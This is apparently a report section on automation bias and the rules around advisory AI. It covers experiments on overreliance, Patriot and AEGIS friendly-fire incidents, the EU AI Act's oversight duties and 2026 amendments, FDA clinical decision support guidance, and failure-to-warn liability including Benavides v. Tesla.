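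The researchers found that cadets and the public rejected correct advice at almost the same rate, 44.4% and 45.1%. These figures are hard to interpret because they appear to count everyone who did not switch to the AI's answer, including people who had already chosen it. If about half of the trials carried correct advice, the public would have had to reject nine in ten pieces of it, which is implausible for people whose first answers were often right. So the experiment leaves open whether the cadets' lower overreliance came with more underreliance.

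Cadets responded more than the public did to what they were told about the source of the advice. They changed 8.5% of their answers when the researchers said the AI or analyst had been extensively tested, and 4.6% when testing was still under way. The public changed 11.7% and 11.4%. Responding to such information would be sensible in real use, but it could not help here because the researchers had made the advice right or wrong at random.

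These results do not show that West Point's training caused the difference, because the groups also differed in other ways. West Point selects its students, and people who want to become officers may already be more confident in their own judgement. The cadets all attended an American academy, whereas the public came from nine countries. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after language models had become far more familiar.

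The cadets were also much better at the task. On the practice images, they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the public. The public did barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. The researchers adjusted for practice accuracy, but five images give only a rough measure of a person's skill.

Their analysis also gives little support to the idea that knowledge of AI made the difference. After they accounted for each person's group, neither background in AI nor trust in it predicted who followed wrong advice. To find out whether the training works, an academy could randomly assign some cadets to it and test them alongside cadets who have not yet taken it. The two groups would then be similar on average in everything except the training.

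Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove that training was the cause.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Training is easier to apply when the working procedure supports it. A nurse trained to weigh an alert against other evidence will find this hard if the alert arrives first. One remedy is to have people record their own decision before seeing the machine's advice.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this procedure and two others that encourage people to think, one that delayed the advice and one that showed it only on request. In their experiment with 199 people, these procedures reduced overreliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation. However, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The procedures also helped people who enjoy demanding thinking more than those who don't, so some of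 the people who need them may benefit least.

Answering before seeing the AI's analysis appears to add only a modest amount of time, at least for long tasks. In Everett, Bunning and colleagues' *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), 70 US physicians worked on written cases with a version of GPT-4 that compared its own analysis with theirs. Some saw the AI's analysis first, while others gave their own answers first. Among those who followed the instructions, answering first took an average of 723 seconds per case, 92 seconds longer than seeing the AI's analysis first. A physician with 40 such cases would need about an extra hour.

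These physicians did not seem to mind deciding first, since about 95% in each group said they would use the tool in their daily work. But deciding first did not improve their results. Those who did so scored 82%, compared with 85% for those who saw the AI first, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who saw the AI first did significantly better on final diagnoses and next steps, which matter most to the patient.

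This does not contradict the earlier experiment, because Everett and colleagues did not plant errors and the AI alone scored about 90%. When a system is that accurate, physicians gain by moving towards its advice, whatever their reasons. Deciding first would be more useful on cases where the system is wrong. After the physicians who decided first saw the AI's analysis, their scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

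The procedure also had an unexpected effect on the AI. Physicians who decided first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. In a sample of these cases, the AI's list, which was meant to be independent, included all of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with only 3% when the AI went first. A physician who sees the same diagnoses may take this as confirmation, even though the AI is partly repeating the physician's own answers. The software could avoid this by producing its analysis before it receives those answers.

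Users cannot decide before seeing the system's recommendation if its alert is what draws their attention to the problem, or if they have only seconds to act. Military air defence often involves both difficulties.

### Patriot and AEGIS

The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's AEGIS are air defence systems that track aircraft and missiles, identify threats and can fire without human input. They work in similar ways, but the two services have used them very differently, according to CSET. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, partly because ballistic missiles leave little time to decide. Critics said Patriot training emphasised rote drills over judgement. Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War gave its operators another reason to trust it.

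During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 after mistaking them for threats, killing three people. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the system was not in automatic mode, and an operator confirmed the engagement after the system misidentified the target. Requiring human approval offers little protection if operators have mainly practised approving quickly.

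The Navy gave people a larger role. Several qualified sailors on an AEGIS ship help identify each radar contact, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual warned them that the equipment for telling friend from foe might be malfunctioning.

This approach did not prevent a much deadlier mistake in July 1988, when the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. AEGIS had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military aircraft. They were fighting Iranian boats at the time and had intelligence warnings of an attack, and an Iraqi jet had struck another US ship, the USS Stark, a year earlier.

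Kahn and colleagues write that the crew rejected the system's output, which would make this a case of underreliance. CSET, in a report that shares an author with theirs, writes that the crew did not seem to recognise the information. If so, the crew misread AEGIS more than they distrusted it, and training them to trust it more would not have helped. The 1991 manual appeared three years after the accident, so it does not show what this crew had learned.

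The contrast between the services has the same weakness as the comparison between cadets and the public. The Army and Navy differed in their equipment, crews and missions as well as their training, and a handful of accidents cannot show which approach is safer. In a 2005 review, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, attributed the Patriot incidents to a series of human and machine failures and criticized the system's displays, software and operating rules as poorly suited to the mission. An operator who had learned to question Patriot's output would still have had to use those displays, follow those rules and decide in very little time.

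## What do regulators require users to be told and trained in?

For many civilian systems, the European Union's AI Act will require makers to explain the limits of the system's advice and deployers to assign trained people to oversee it. The Act would not apply to a system like Patriot, because it excludes AI that armed forces use exclusively for military purposes. US requirements vary more by field. In medicine, they depend largely on whether a clinician can check the basis for a recommendation.

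### The EU's chain of duties

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, reserves most of its duties for "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, as with software that helps police assess a person's risk of becoming a crime victim. (VioGén has this purpose, but the Act covers it only if its formula counts as AI.) Others are high-risk because they are regulated products, or safety components of such products, that need an outside assessment before sale. Many diagnostic programs qualify as medical devices.

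The chain starts with the instructions for use, which must give deployers "concise, complete, correct and clear information". The list of required contents on the European Commission's *Article 13* page covers most of the six questions an operator needs answered:

| What the operator needs to know | What the instructions must contain |
|---|---|
| Intended use | The system's "intended purpose" |
| Operating limits | Known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect accuracy |
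| Accuracy by condition and group | The accuracy the maker measured and expects and, "when appropriate", results for specific groups |
| Typical failures | Circumstances that may create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including foreseeable misuse |
| The meaning of silence | Nothing specific |
| When to stop | The measures that let people oversee the system |

Article 13 does not specify a measure of accuracy, so the maker of a sepsis alert might state only an AUC. A nurse could not tell from that figure that the alert misses two in three patients with sepsis. The words "when appropriate" also give makers some room to leave out results for particular groups.

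Article 14 requires makers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively, by building safeguards into it or by specifying measures for the deployer to take. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limitations, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on it, which the Act calls automation bias.

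Deployers of systems that identify people remotely, such as facial recognition, may not act on a match until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Separate checks might avoid the problem in Skitka's experiment, where two-person crews made as many errors as individuals. But two officers who compare the same pair of similar faces could still make the same mistake. National or EU law can waive the requirement for police and border authorities where it would be disproportionate.

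The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out deployers' own duties. They must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". If they have reason to think the system may be dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, they must stop using it and inform the maker and the authorities. Police may not take a decision that harms someone's legal position solely because facial recognition software has matched the person to recorded images. This rule resembles Detroit's settlement with Robert Williams.

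The word "authority" matters for nurses like Melissa Beebe, who needed a physician's approval to override a sepsis alert. A European hospital that trained its nurses to question an alert but did not let them act on their doubts would have trouble showing compliance. Deployers may still try to show it through documents alone. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), reports that teams often point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight.

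The chain also depends on a deployer, and the Act's definition of "deployer" excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Someone at home who asks a chatbot about a rash has no employer to provide training or pass on instructions.

### What the EU changed in July 2026

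None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them shortly before the first ones were due to start. They were delayed by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and by 12 months, to 2 August 2028, for regulated products and their safety components.

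A maker that sold even one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. In 2030, a hospital could therefore buy a diagnostic program without the information Article 13 requires, although medical device law would still require instructions of some kind.

The amendments also changed Article 4, which requires makers and deployers to teach their staff about AI, whatever the risk level of their systems. They previously had to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy". Now they must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", and they do not have to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The old wording also asked for a best effort rather than a guarantee, but it set a goal, a sufficient level,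 that a regulator could have used to judge a training course. An employer can now argue that it has complied by offering a course, even if its staff learned little.

A November 2025 proposal would have replaced the mandatory duty, according to Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*. In *EU AI Act* (2026), KI-Campus, a German platform that offers AI courses, welcomes the decision to keep the duty.

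The new wording may make little difference to overreliance, because the evidence that general courses on AI reduce it is weak. Article 26 will require training for operators of high-risk systems in any case.

### Which advisory systems are safety components?

The amended Act also narrows the definition of a safety component. A component now has a safety function if "its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety" of people or property. Systems used only for "non-safety related aspects of user assistance", performance, efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control do not count as safety components, but any system "the failure or malfunctioning of which would endanger health and safety" still counts.

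For advisory systems, the results would look roughly like this:

| Advisory system | Position under the amended Act |
|---|---|
| A warning of dangerous pressure in an industrial boiler | High-risk if the boiler needs an outside assessment |
| Advice on saving fuel in the same boiler | Not high-risk, unless a failure could make the boiler dangerous |
| Diagnostic software that is itself a medical device | High-risk if it needs an outside assessment, even though it is not a component of anything |
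| Driver assistance or a cockpit warning | Possibly high-risk, but vehicle or aviation law has to supply the detailed duties |
| A general chatbot that someone asks about a rash | Usually not high-risk, because its maker does not offer it for diagnosis |

The maker's description of a system's purpose therefore matters a lot. But the Act also counts promotional materials as evidence of that purpose, so a company could not easily advertise a product as preventing accidents and then deny in the manual that it has a safety function.

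What counts as a failure is less clear. The fuel-saving software has failed if it crashes and the boiler overheats, but if a language model gives dangerous advice while working as designed, its maker might argue that nothing malfunctioned. Regulators would probably reject this argument where the danger was obvious, but the definition does not settle whether such advice is a failure.

Separate laws already covered cars and aircraft, and those laws will include similar requirements in time. The amendments treat machinery the same way. The European Commission must add matching requirements to machinery law, and these should apply by 2 August 2028. By August 2027, it must also specify where other product laws already give equal or better protection, so that makers can skip the corresponding duties in the AI Act. Those duties could include parts of Articles 13 and 14.

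Under one amendment, if a company turns another maker's general-purpose system into a high-risk product, such as a tool for diagnosing patients, the original maker must tell the company about "known limitations and failure modes" and provide technical documentation. The maker can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, so adding a sentence to its terms could allow it to withhold what it knows about failures.

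### Can the law make people aware of automation bias?

The term *automation bias* rarely appears in legislation, and lawyers disagree about how much good it does there. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses on makers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. It also says the duty to make people aware of the bias is hard to enforce. An inspector who finds automation bias mentioned in a manual still cannot tell whether a nurse keeps it in mind during a night shift.

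Awareness of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. In the experiments described earlier, teaching people about the bias reduced students' commission errors but not their omission errors, and had no detectable effect on professional pilots. The experiments suggest that if makers could comply with Article 14 just by telling people about the bias, compliance would do little for safety.

Defenders of Article 14 can reply that it requires more than awareness of automation bias. The system must also let people notice malfunctions and interpret its output, and Article 9 ranks design changes above information as a way to reduce risk. The receiver on the Royal Majesty, which showed the loss of its satellite signal in tiny letters, would probably have failed these requirements however much the ship's officers knew about the bias, and a paragraph about it in the manual would not have fixed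 the problem.

This reply is more convincing for design than for context, because a maker cannot control how many patients a nurse has to look after. Article 26 also preserves "the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources and activities", so a hospital might assign oversight to a well-trained nurse who has no time to do it. Whether that breaches the duty to provide "necessary support" will depend on how regulators and courts interpret that phrase.

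"Effectively overseen" also lacks a test. Regulators could create one by asking makers to plant errors in the system's advice and measure how many typical operators catch. This would cost more than checking a manual, but it would show whether oversight works rather than whether people have heard of automation bias.

Other critics doubt that an individual can oversee these systems at all. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, favours Ben Green's proposal for institutional oversight. An organisation would have to justify its use of a system, evaluate it, and then obtain approval through a democratic review. This could keep a poor system out of use, which a nurse on shift cannot do. Someone would still have to catch the mistakes that even a good system makes.

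### The FDA's rules for software that advises clinicians

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including much of the software that advises clinicians. In 2016 Congress exempted software that meets four criteria. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces the document in which the agency explains how it interprets them:

| Criterion | What it means |
|---|---|
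| No images or signals | The software does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors |
| Medical information | It displays or analyses information such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines |
| Recommendations to professionals | It supports a health professional's judgement and does not replace or direct it |
| Independent review | The professional can review the basis for a recommendation and so does not have to rely primarily on it |

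Software that fails any of the four criteria remains a device. AI that reads mammograms fails because it analyses images, and software that makes recommendations to patients fails because its users are not professionals.

To make independent review possible, the FDA recommends that makers describe the intended users and patients, the data the software needs, how it reaches its recommendations and how well it performed in clinical studies. The software should also flag missing or corrupted data for the individual patient. Such a warning would have helped the pharmacist whose dosing program was using last month's laboratory results. The agency wants makers to put the most important information first and avoid "information overload".

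One example in the guidance is software that reads a patient's records, including the latest mammography report, and suggests follow-up options. Its maker trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, but does not tell clinicians which variables influenced a suggestion, whether the cases used to test it were independent of the training cases, or how the cases varied by breast density and ethnicity. The FDA would regulate this software as a device because clinicians cannot judge whether the results apply to their patients.

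Makers therefore have a strong reason to explain their software, since a good enough explanation can exempt it from regulation. However, a clinician who can review a recommendation may not do so, just as most people in Kim and colleagues' 2025 experiment never opened a source. The FDA may ask for evidence from usability tests if it doubts that clinicians can review a recommendation. But in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a March briefing, an official said that the agency has no specific advice on what those tests should involve. The official also said that software built on a large language model can qualify for the exemption if it sufficiently enables independent review.

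### A single recommendation

The FDA revised its guidance on clinical decision support software on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a correction on 29 January. In the 2022 version, the FDA had treated software that gave one specific answer as a medical device. It warned that automation bias might be more likely with a single answer than with a list of options, according to JD Supra's *FDA Finalizes Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*.

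The FDA's new guidance drops the warning about single answers. Software that gives a single answer is still a device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the requirements for devices if "only one option is clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria. Its examples include software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics.

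A reasonable argument for this change is that when only one treatment is suitable, listing others would give a clinician more ways to go wrong. But the software may be mistaken about there being only one, and a clinician who never sees the alternatives is less likely to notice. Adam Hart's patient needed something other than the standard fluids because her kidneys could not handle them. The National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) points out that the guidance does not explain how the FDA will judge whether an option is the only appropriate one.

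### Decisions under time pressure

Lawyers describe the FDA's position on urgent decisions differently. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software* explains that in 2022 the agency excluded software for time-critical decisions under the criterion on recommendations to professionals. The National Law Review article reports that the January version removed most of this language but left one reference, possibly by mistake. Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* states that software for time-critical decisions is still subject to regulation as a device.

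The guidance supports Arnall Golden Gregory's conclusion. In the reissued version, the FDA deleted the leftover reference and now considers urgency only under the independent-review criterion. Software for a "critical, time-sensitive task or decision" fails that criterion because a clinician is "unlikely to have sufficient time to independently review the basis of the recommendation". Software has to meet all four criteria, so moving the rule did not exempt time-critical software.

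The passage on automation bias moved to the same place. It describes errors of commission and omission, and states that the bias increases when people have to act urgently. That claim is too definite, because experiments on time pressure have produced mixed results. But a clinician who has no time to check a recommendation cannot review it independently, whether or not urgency increases the bias.

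The guidance names an alert for sepsis or stroke as an example of a device. A program that predicts heart problems over the long term can qualify for the leniency for single recommendations, but one that predicts heart problems in the next 24 hours cannot. At the March briefing, an FDA official said that some 24-hour predictions might still leave enough time for review, and that use in acute care does not by itself make software a device.

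Overall, the changes are fairly modest. Cooley, in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), calls them incremental, and Covington, in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), does not see a fundamental deregulatory shift. The guidance is also not legally binding, so a maker can try to meet the criteria in other ways.

### The rule on health record software

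A separate federal rule covered the health record software in which many of these tools run. From January 2025, companies with government-certified software had to give users a standard set of 31 items of information about any predictive model they supplied, including its intended use, its known limitations and the results of tests on outside data. The set worked much like a model card inside the patient record system.

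The government dropped this requirement in October 2026, having cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. No trial has shown that such cards improve clinicians' decisions. However, a hospital could also use the information to choose a model or decide which wards should have it, and the lack of a trial does not show that it was useless for that. Hospitals can still ask for the same details before they buy, but a small hospital may have little power to insist. Makers that want the FDA's exemption have a reason to publish similar information, but those whose software is a device, such as a sepsis alert, lack that incentive.

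### The case for lighter rules

Supporters of the EU amendments argue that the original timetable had become unworkable. The technical standards that explain how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the law. According to the preamble to the amendments, keeping the old date would have raised costs significantly without good reason. The preamble also describes the literacy duty as an extra burden, particularly for smaller companies, and the old definition of a safety component as one that could have classified systems as high-risk without enough justification.

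In the United States, King & Spalding's *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance* objects that the FDA's 2022 guidance added conditions to the criterion on recommendations that are not in the statute, including the one on time-critical decisions. Senator Bill Cassidy also considered the guidance an unacceptable departure from what Congress had passed, according to Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, was among those who worried that developers would limit their software's capabilities to avoid costly regulation.

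Gottlieb's concern is serious, because patients can die when useful advice never reaches a clinician, just as they can when the advice is wrong. A rule that rewards makers for listing several options when they know the best one could make their software worse. The FDA's current commissioner, Marty Makary, presented the new guidance as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". But the agency did not ask for public comments first, so doctors and patients had no formal chance to object to the leniency for single recommendations before it took effect. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call the lack of prior public comment unusual for changes of this size.

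The EU's argument about missing standards is stronger for the duty to ensure human oversight than for the duty to inform users. Without an agreed test, a maker would struggle to prove that people can effectively oversee its system. But makers don't need a technical standard to state what a system is for, how often it was wrong in testing and where it should not be used. Sendak and colleagues fitted most of this information on a single page in 2020.

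## When is a maker liable for failing to warn?

After an injury, courts decide whether the maker should have disclosed more than regulators required, and whether it owes the victim money. In the United States, product liability is mainly state law, but many courts draw on the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a 1998 summary by the judges, lawyers and scholars of the American Law Institute.

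### The American test

Under section 2(c) of the Restatement, a product is defective if reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced a foreseeable risk and their absence makes the product "not reasonably safe". The victim must also prove that this absence caused the harm. Take the dosing program that kept using last month's laboratory results after its link to the laboratory failed. If a patient whose kidneys have since deteriorated receives an overdose, the patient's lawyer has to establish four things:

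1. The risk was foreseeable. Data links fail often enough that a careful maker would have thought about it.
2. A reasonable warning would have reduced the risk. "Laboratory link down: check kidney function before dosing" costs little to display and tells the pharmacist what to do.
3. The maker gave no such warning, and the program was not reasonably safe without it.
4. The warning would have prevented this overdose. If the pharmacist would have ignored it, the claim fails.

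Makers do not have to warn about obvious or generally known risks. The Restatement's commentary explains that people may ignore such warnings and then pay less attention to the ones they need, which is a form of habituation. Whether a risk is obvious can depend on how specifically it is described. Most people know that driving without watching the road is dangerous, but far fewer know which obstacles a driver-assistance system will fail to brake for.

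### Warning the doctor instead of the patient

Under the learned intermediary rule, the maker of a prescription drug or medical device can usually meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor, who knows the patient, can weigh the risks and can pass on what the patient needs to hear. The Restatement makes an exception where the maker has reason to know that no clinician will be in a position to do this.

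A maker that warns the doctor may still have to warn the hospital. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), the Supreme Court of Washington State held that the maker of a surgical robot also had to warn the hospital that bought it, because the hospital decides which surgeons may use it.

The learned intermediary rule assumes that professionals exercise their own judgement. The mammography experiments give some reason to doubt this when software advises them, since even very experienced radiologists were usually wrong when the suggested rating was wrong. The rule also does little to protect the maker of a general chatbot, because someone at home can ask it about a rash without going through a doctor.

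### Risks that appear after the sale

Under Section 10 of the Restatement, a seller has to give a warning after a sale if a reasonable person would, which depends on four conditions. The seller must know, or have reason to know, of a substantial risk. It must be able to identify the users and reasonably assume that they are unaware of the risk. It must be able to reach them with a warning they can act on. The risk must be serious enough to justify the effort.

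A toaster maker may not know who owns its toasters, but a company that updates its software over the internet can usually reach every user within days, and its records may show how people misuse the product. Such a company would therefore struggle to argue that it could not find its users. Not every state recognises a duty to warn after sale, though.

### Would the user have heeded the warning?

A victim normally has to prove that the missing warning would probably have prevented the harm, meaning a chance above 50%. In the hypothetical example of how a warning works, only about 17% of readers noticed the warning and acted on it. Such a warning might prevent one accident in six, but no victim could use that figure to prove that it would probably have saved them, so the maker could leave it out and never have to pay damages.

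Courts in some states, including New Jersey, deal with this by presuming that the user would have followed an adequate warning unless the maker proves otherwise. This has the opposite flaw, because the maker may also have to pay in the other five cases. California's courts have declined to adopt the presumption. Where the victim must prove that the user would have followed a warning, a company that left out a general disclaimer can cite experiments in which such disclaimers changed very little.

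### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S along a two-lane rural road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. The system limited the car to 45 mph on such roads, but McGee was pressing the accelerator and had reached 62 mph. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car passed a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

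*Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) records that the car detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but did not warn McGee about them or brake. McGee testified that he knew he was responsible for driving safely and that the car would not stop for stop signs. But he also thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes, and he expected it to stop for a parked car.

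In the three months McGee had owned the car, Autopilot had recorded 23 "strikeouts" against him for inattention. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and turning Autopilot on again. Tesla had recorded this misuse but had not significantly restricted his access to the feature.

Benavides's estate and Angulo settled with McGee separately and made four claims against Tesla. In June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom sent two of them, defective design and failure to warn, to a jury. She dismissed the manufacturing defect claim because nothing suggested that McGee's car differed from Tesla's intended design. She also dismissed the negligent misrepresentation claim because there was no evidence that the victims themselves had relied on anything Tesla said.

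### Why the warning claim reached the jury

Tesla argued that it had no duty to warn McGee that not watching the road is dangerous, because every licensed driver knows this. Bloom rejected this description of the danger. She considered instead whether people would recognise the danger of relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision, and she thought reasonable people could disagree about that, given the product's name and Tesla's statements about its safety. Florida law also excuses a maker if the particular user already knew of the danger, but McGee's testimony about his "copilot" did not settle whether he knew. The victims did not have to be Tesla's customers, because Florida courts allow bystanders to sue over an inadequate warning to the user.

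Tesla then pointed to its warnings, which were messages on the car's screen telling McGee to keep his hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. In Florida, a warning should also mention the danger of ignoring it, such as serious injury or death. The messages did not, so Bloom considered them closer to instructions.

The owner's manual mentioned injury and death in several of its warnings about the limits of the cruise control, steering and emergency braking, but McGee had never read it. Under Florida law, a user who has not read a warning usually cannot claim that its inadequacy caused an accident. Judge Bloom applied an exception for cases in which the maker's choices kept the user from reading the warning. Mary Cummings, an expert for the plaintiffs, had testified that the electronic manual was difficult to access, and Bloom left the jury to decide whether this was why McGee had not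 read it.

By this reasoning, a well-written warning may not protect a maker who puts it where few people will find it. But the ruling only allowed the claim to go to trial.

### How the jury arrived at $243 million

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible for the crash and Tesla 33%. Tesla had to pay only its share of the compensation. The law firm Hanson Bridgett reports that the jury valued the losses of Benavides's parents at $59 million and Angulo's at $70 million.

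| | Full amount | Tesla's share |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for Benavides's death | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Compensation for Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| **Total compensation** | **$129 million** | **$42.6 million** |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| **Total owed by Tesla** | | **$242.6 million** |

The jury imposed punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, on Tesla alone. Florida allows them only with clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. A carmaker's conduct must show a reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter. Bloom had let the jury consider such damages partly because US accident investigators had advised Tesla, after a fatal crash in 2016, to limit Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for. An expert for the plaintiffs reported that Tesla had the technology to do this.

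The verdict doesn't establish that Tesla's warnings were inadequate. The jury also heard three theories of defective design, concerning where Autopilot could operate, how it monitored drivers and when the car braked. In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that nothing shows which theory the jury accepted.

The result also depended on who sued. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* notes that most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers. In most states, a driver who was 67% at fault would have recovered nothing. Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement offer, according to Fortune (2025).

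### The arguments on appeal

Tesla maintains that McGee alone caused the crash. It argued in its motion that he had never read the paper manuals for his other cars, so an electronic format could not have made the difference. In the 75 seconds before impact, he received one audible alert and four visual ones. Tesla's tests suggested that no top-rated car from 2019 could have avoided the collision. The company also objected that the jury had heard prejudicial evidence about Elon Musk's statements, other accidents and Tesla's handling of crash data.

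The argument about paper manuals is a strong reply to the exception that Bloom applied. It does not address the complaint about the on-screen messages, but a message that mentioned death might not have changed the behaviour of a driver who kept returning to Autopilot after 23 strikeouts. Limiting where Autopilot worked would not have required McGee to heed a warning, but the plaintiffs' experts conceded that he could have been distracted by his phone and crashed without Autopilot.

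Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. She wrote that the trial evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Brett Schreiber, the plaintiffs' lead trial lawyer, told Electrek that Tesla was merely trying to reopen her pretrial rulings (*Tesla has to pay historic $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash*). He said Autopilot and Tesla's misrepresentations of what the system could do played an "integral role" in the crash.

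Tesla took the case to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. On 9 July 2026 the attorneys general of those three states filed a brief supporting the company, as Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports. They want the court to rule for Tesla or order a new trial. If the court upholds Tesla's liability, they want it to remove or at least reduce the punitive damages.

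Florida caps punitive damages at three times the compensation, but the two sides disagree about whether that means the full compensation or only Tesla's share. Three times the full $129 million is $387 million, which would leave the punitive award unchanged. Three times Tesla's share is $127.7 million, and Tesla would then owe about $170 million in total. Tesla and the three states favour the second calculation. Tesla argues that under the first, a company 1% responsible for a $300,000 loss could owe $900,000 in punitive damages and only $3,000 in compensation. Tesla also argues that the US Constitution limits the punitive damages here to the amount of compensation it owes, which would reduce the total to about $85 million.

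Other supporters of Tesla object to punishing a company that followed industry practice. The Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026) argues that Tesla met industry standards and worked to reduce the risks. A coalition led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) opposes any duty to adopt safety features that are not standard. Tesla relies on *Banner*, a 2025 Florida appeals court decision that ruled out punitive damages over another Autopilot crash because the system was "state-of-the-art" and met industry and regulatory standards. Bloom did not follow *Banner* because she saw more evidence in *Benavides* that Tesla had known of the danger and could have reduced it.

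The three states argue mainly that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation. If a driver-assistance system prevents ten deaths and contributes to two, a maker that pays for the two and gets no credit for the ten may decide not to sell it. This argument is weaker when the maker could have kept most of the benefit and avoided some of the harm, as the plaintiffs say Tesla could have done by restricting Autopilot to suitable roads.

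The Chamber of Commerce still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026. A Florida Senate bill to limit the liability of companies that make such systems died in committee in March.

### Mendoza and the name "Autopilot"

Another case nearly tested what happens when a maker's advertising conflicts with its warnings. In February 2023, Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez died when his Tesla Model S hit a fire truck on a California motorway. Autopilot had been on for about 12 minutes. The plaintiffs claimed that Tesla's advertising had led him to believe the car would drive itself. Tesla replied that he had ignored warnings in the manual and in the car.

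In 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria found the name "Autopilot" "plausibly misleading", according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death*. He also allowed claims based on Musk's statements, including one that a car with Autopilot was "probably better" than a human driver. The misrepresentation claim in Benavides had failed because the victims had not relied on Tesla's statements, but Mendoza himself allegedly had. Tesla settled on confidential terms in September 2026, before a jury could decide whether the statements misled him.

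### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It expressly includes software, which the 1985 directive it replaces did not mention. Its preamble treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside any commercial activity.

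The directive has no separate test for failure to warn. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider the instructions and labelling together with the design, the foreseeable uses, the needs of the intended users and any ability of the product to keep learning after sale. According to the preamble, foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as when a machine user loses concentration. A maker would therefore find it hard to defend a system like Autopilot just by showing that the manual told drivers to pay attention.

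Makers also remain responsible for software they control after the sale. They can be liable if an update introduces a defect, or if they fail to supply an update the product needs to stay safe.

Victims still have to prove a defect, harm and a causal link between them, but courts will presume some of this in certain circumstances:

| What has happened | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The maker fails to disclose relevant evidence after the victim has presented a plausible case | The product is defective |
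| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product is defective |
| An obvious malfunction during foreseeable use causes the harm | The product is defective |
| The product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect | The defect caused the harm |
| Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, but the victim shows that a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

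The maker can rebut any of these presumptions. It might show, for example, that a driver would have crashed whatever the instructions said.

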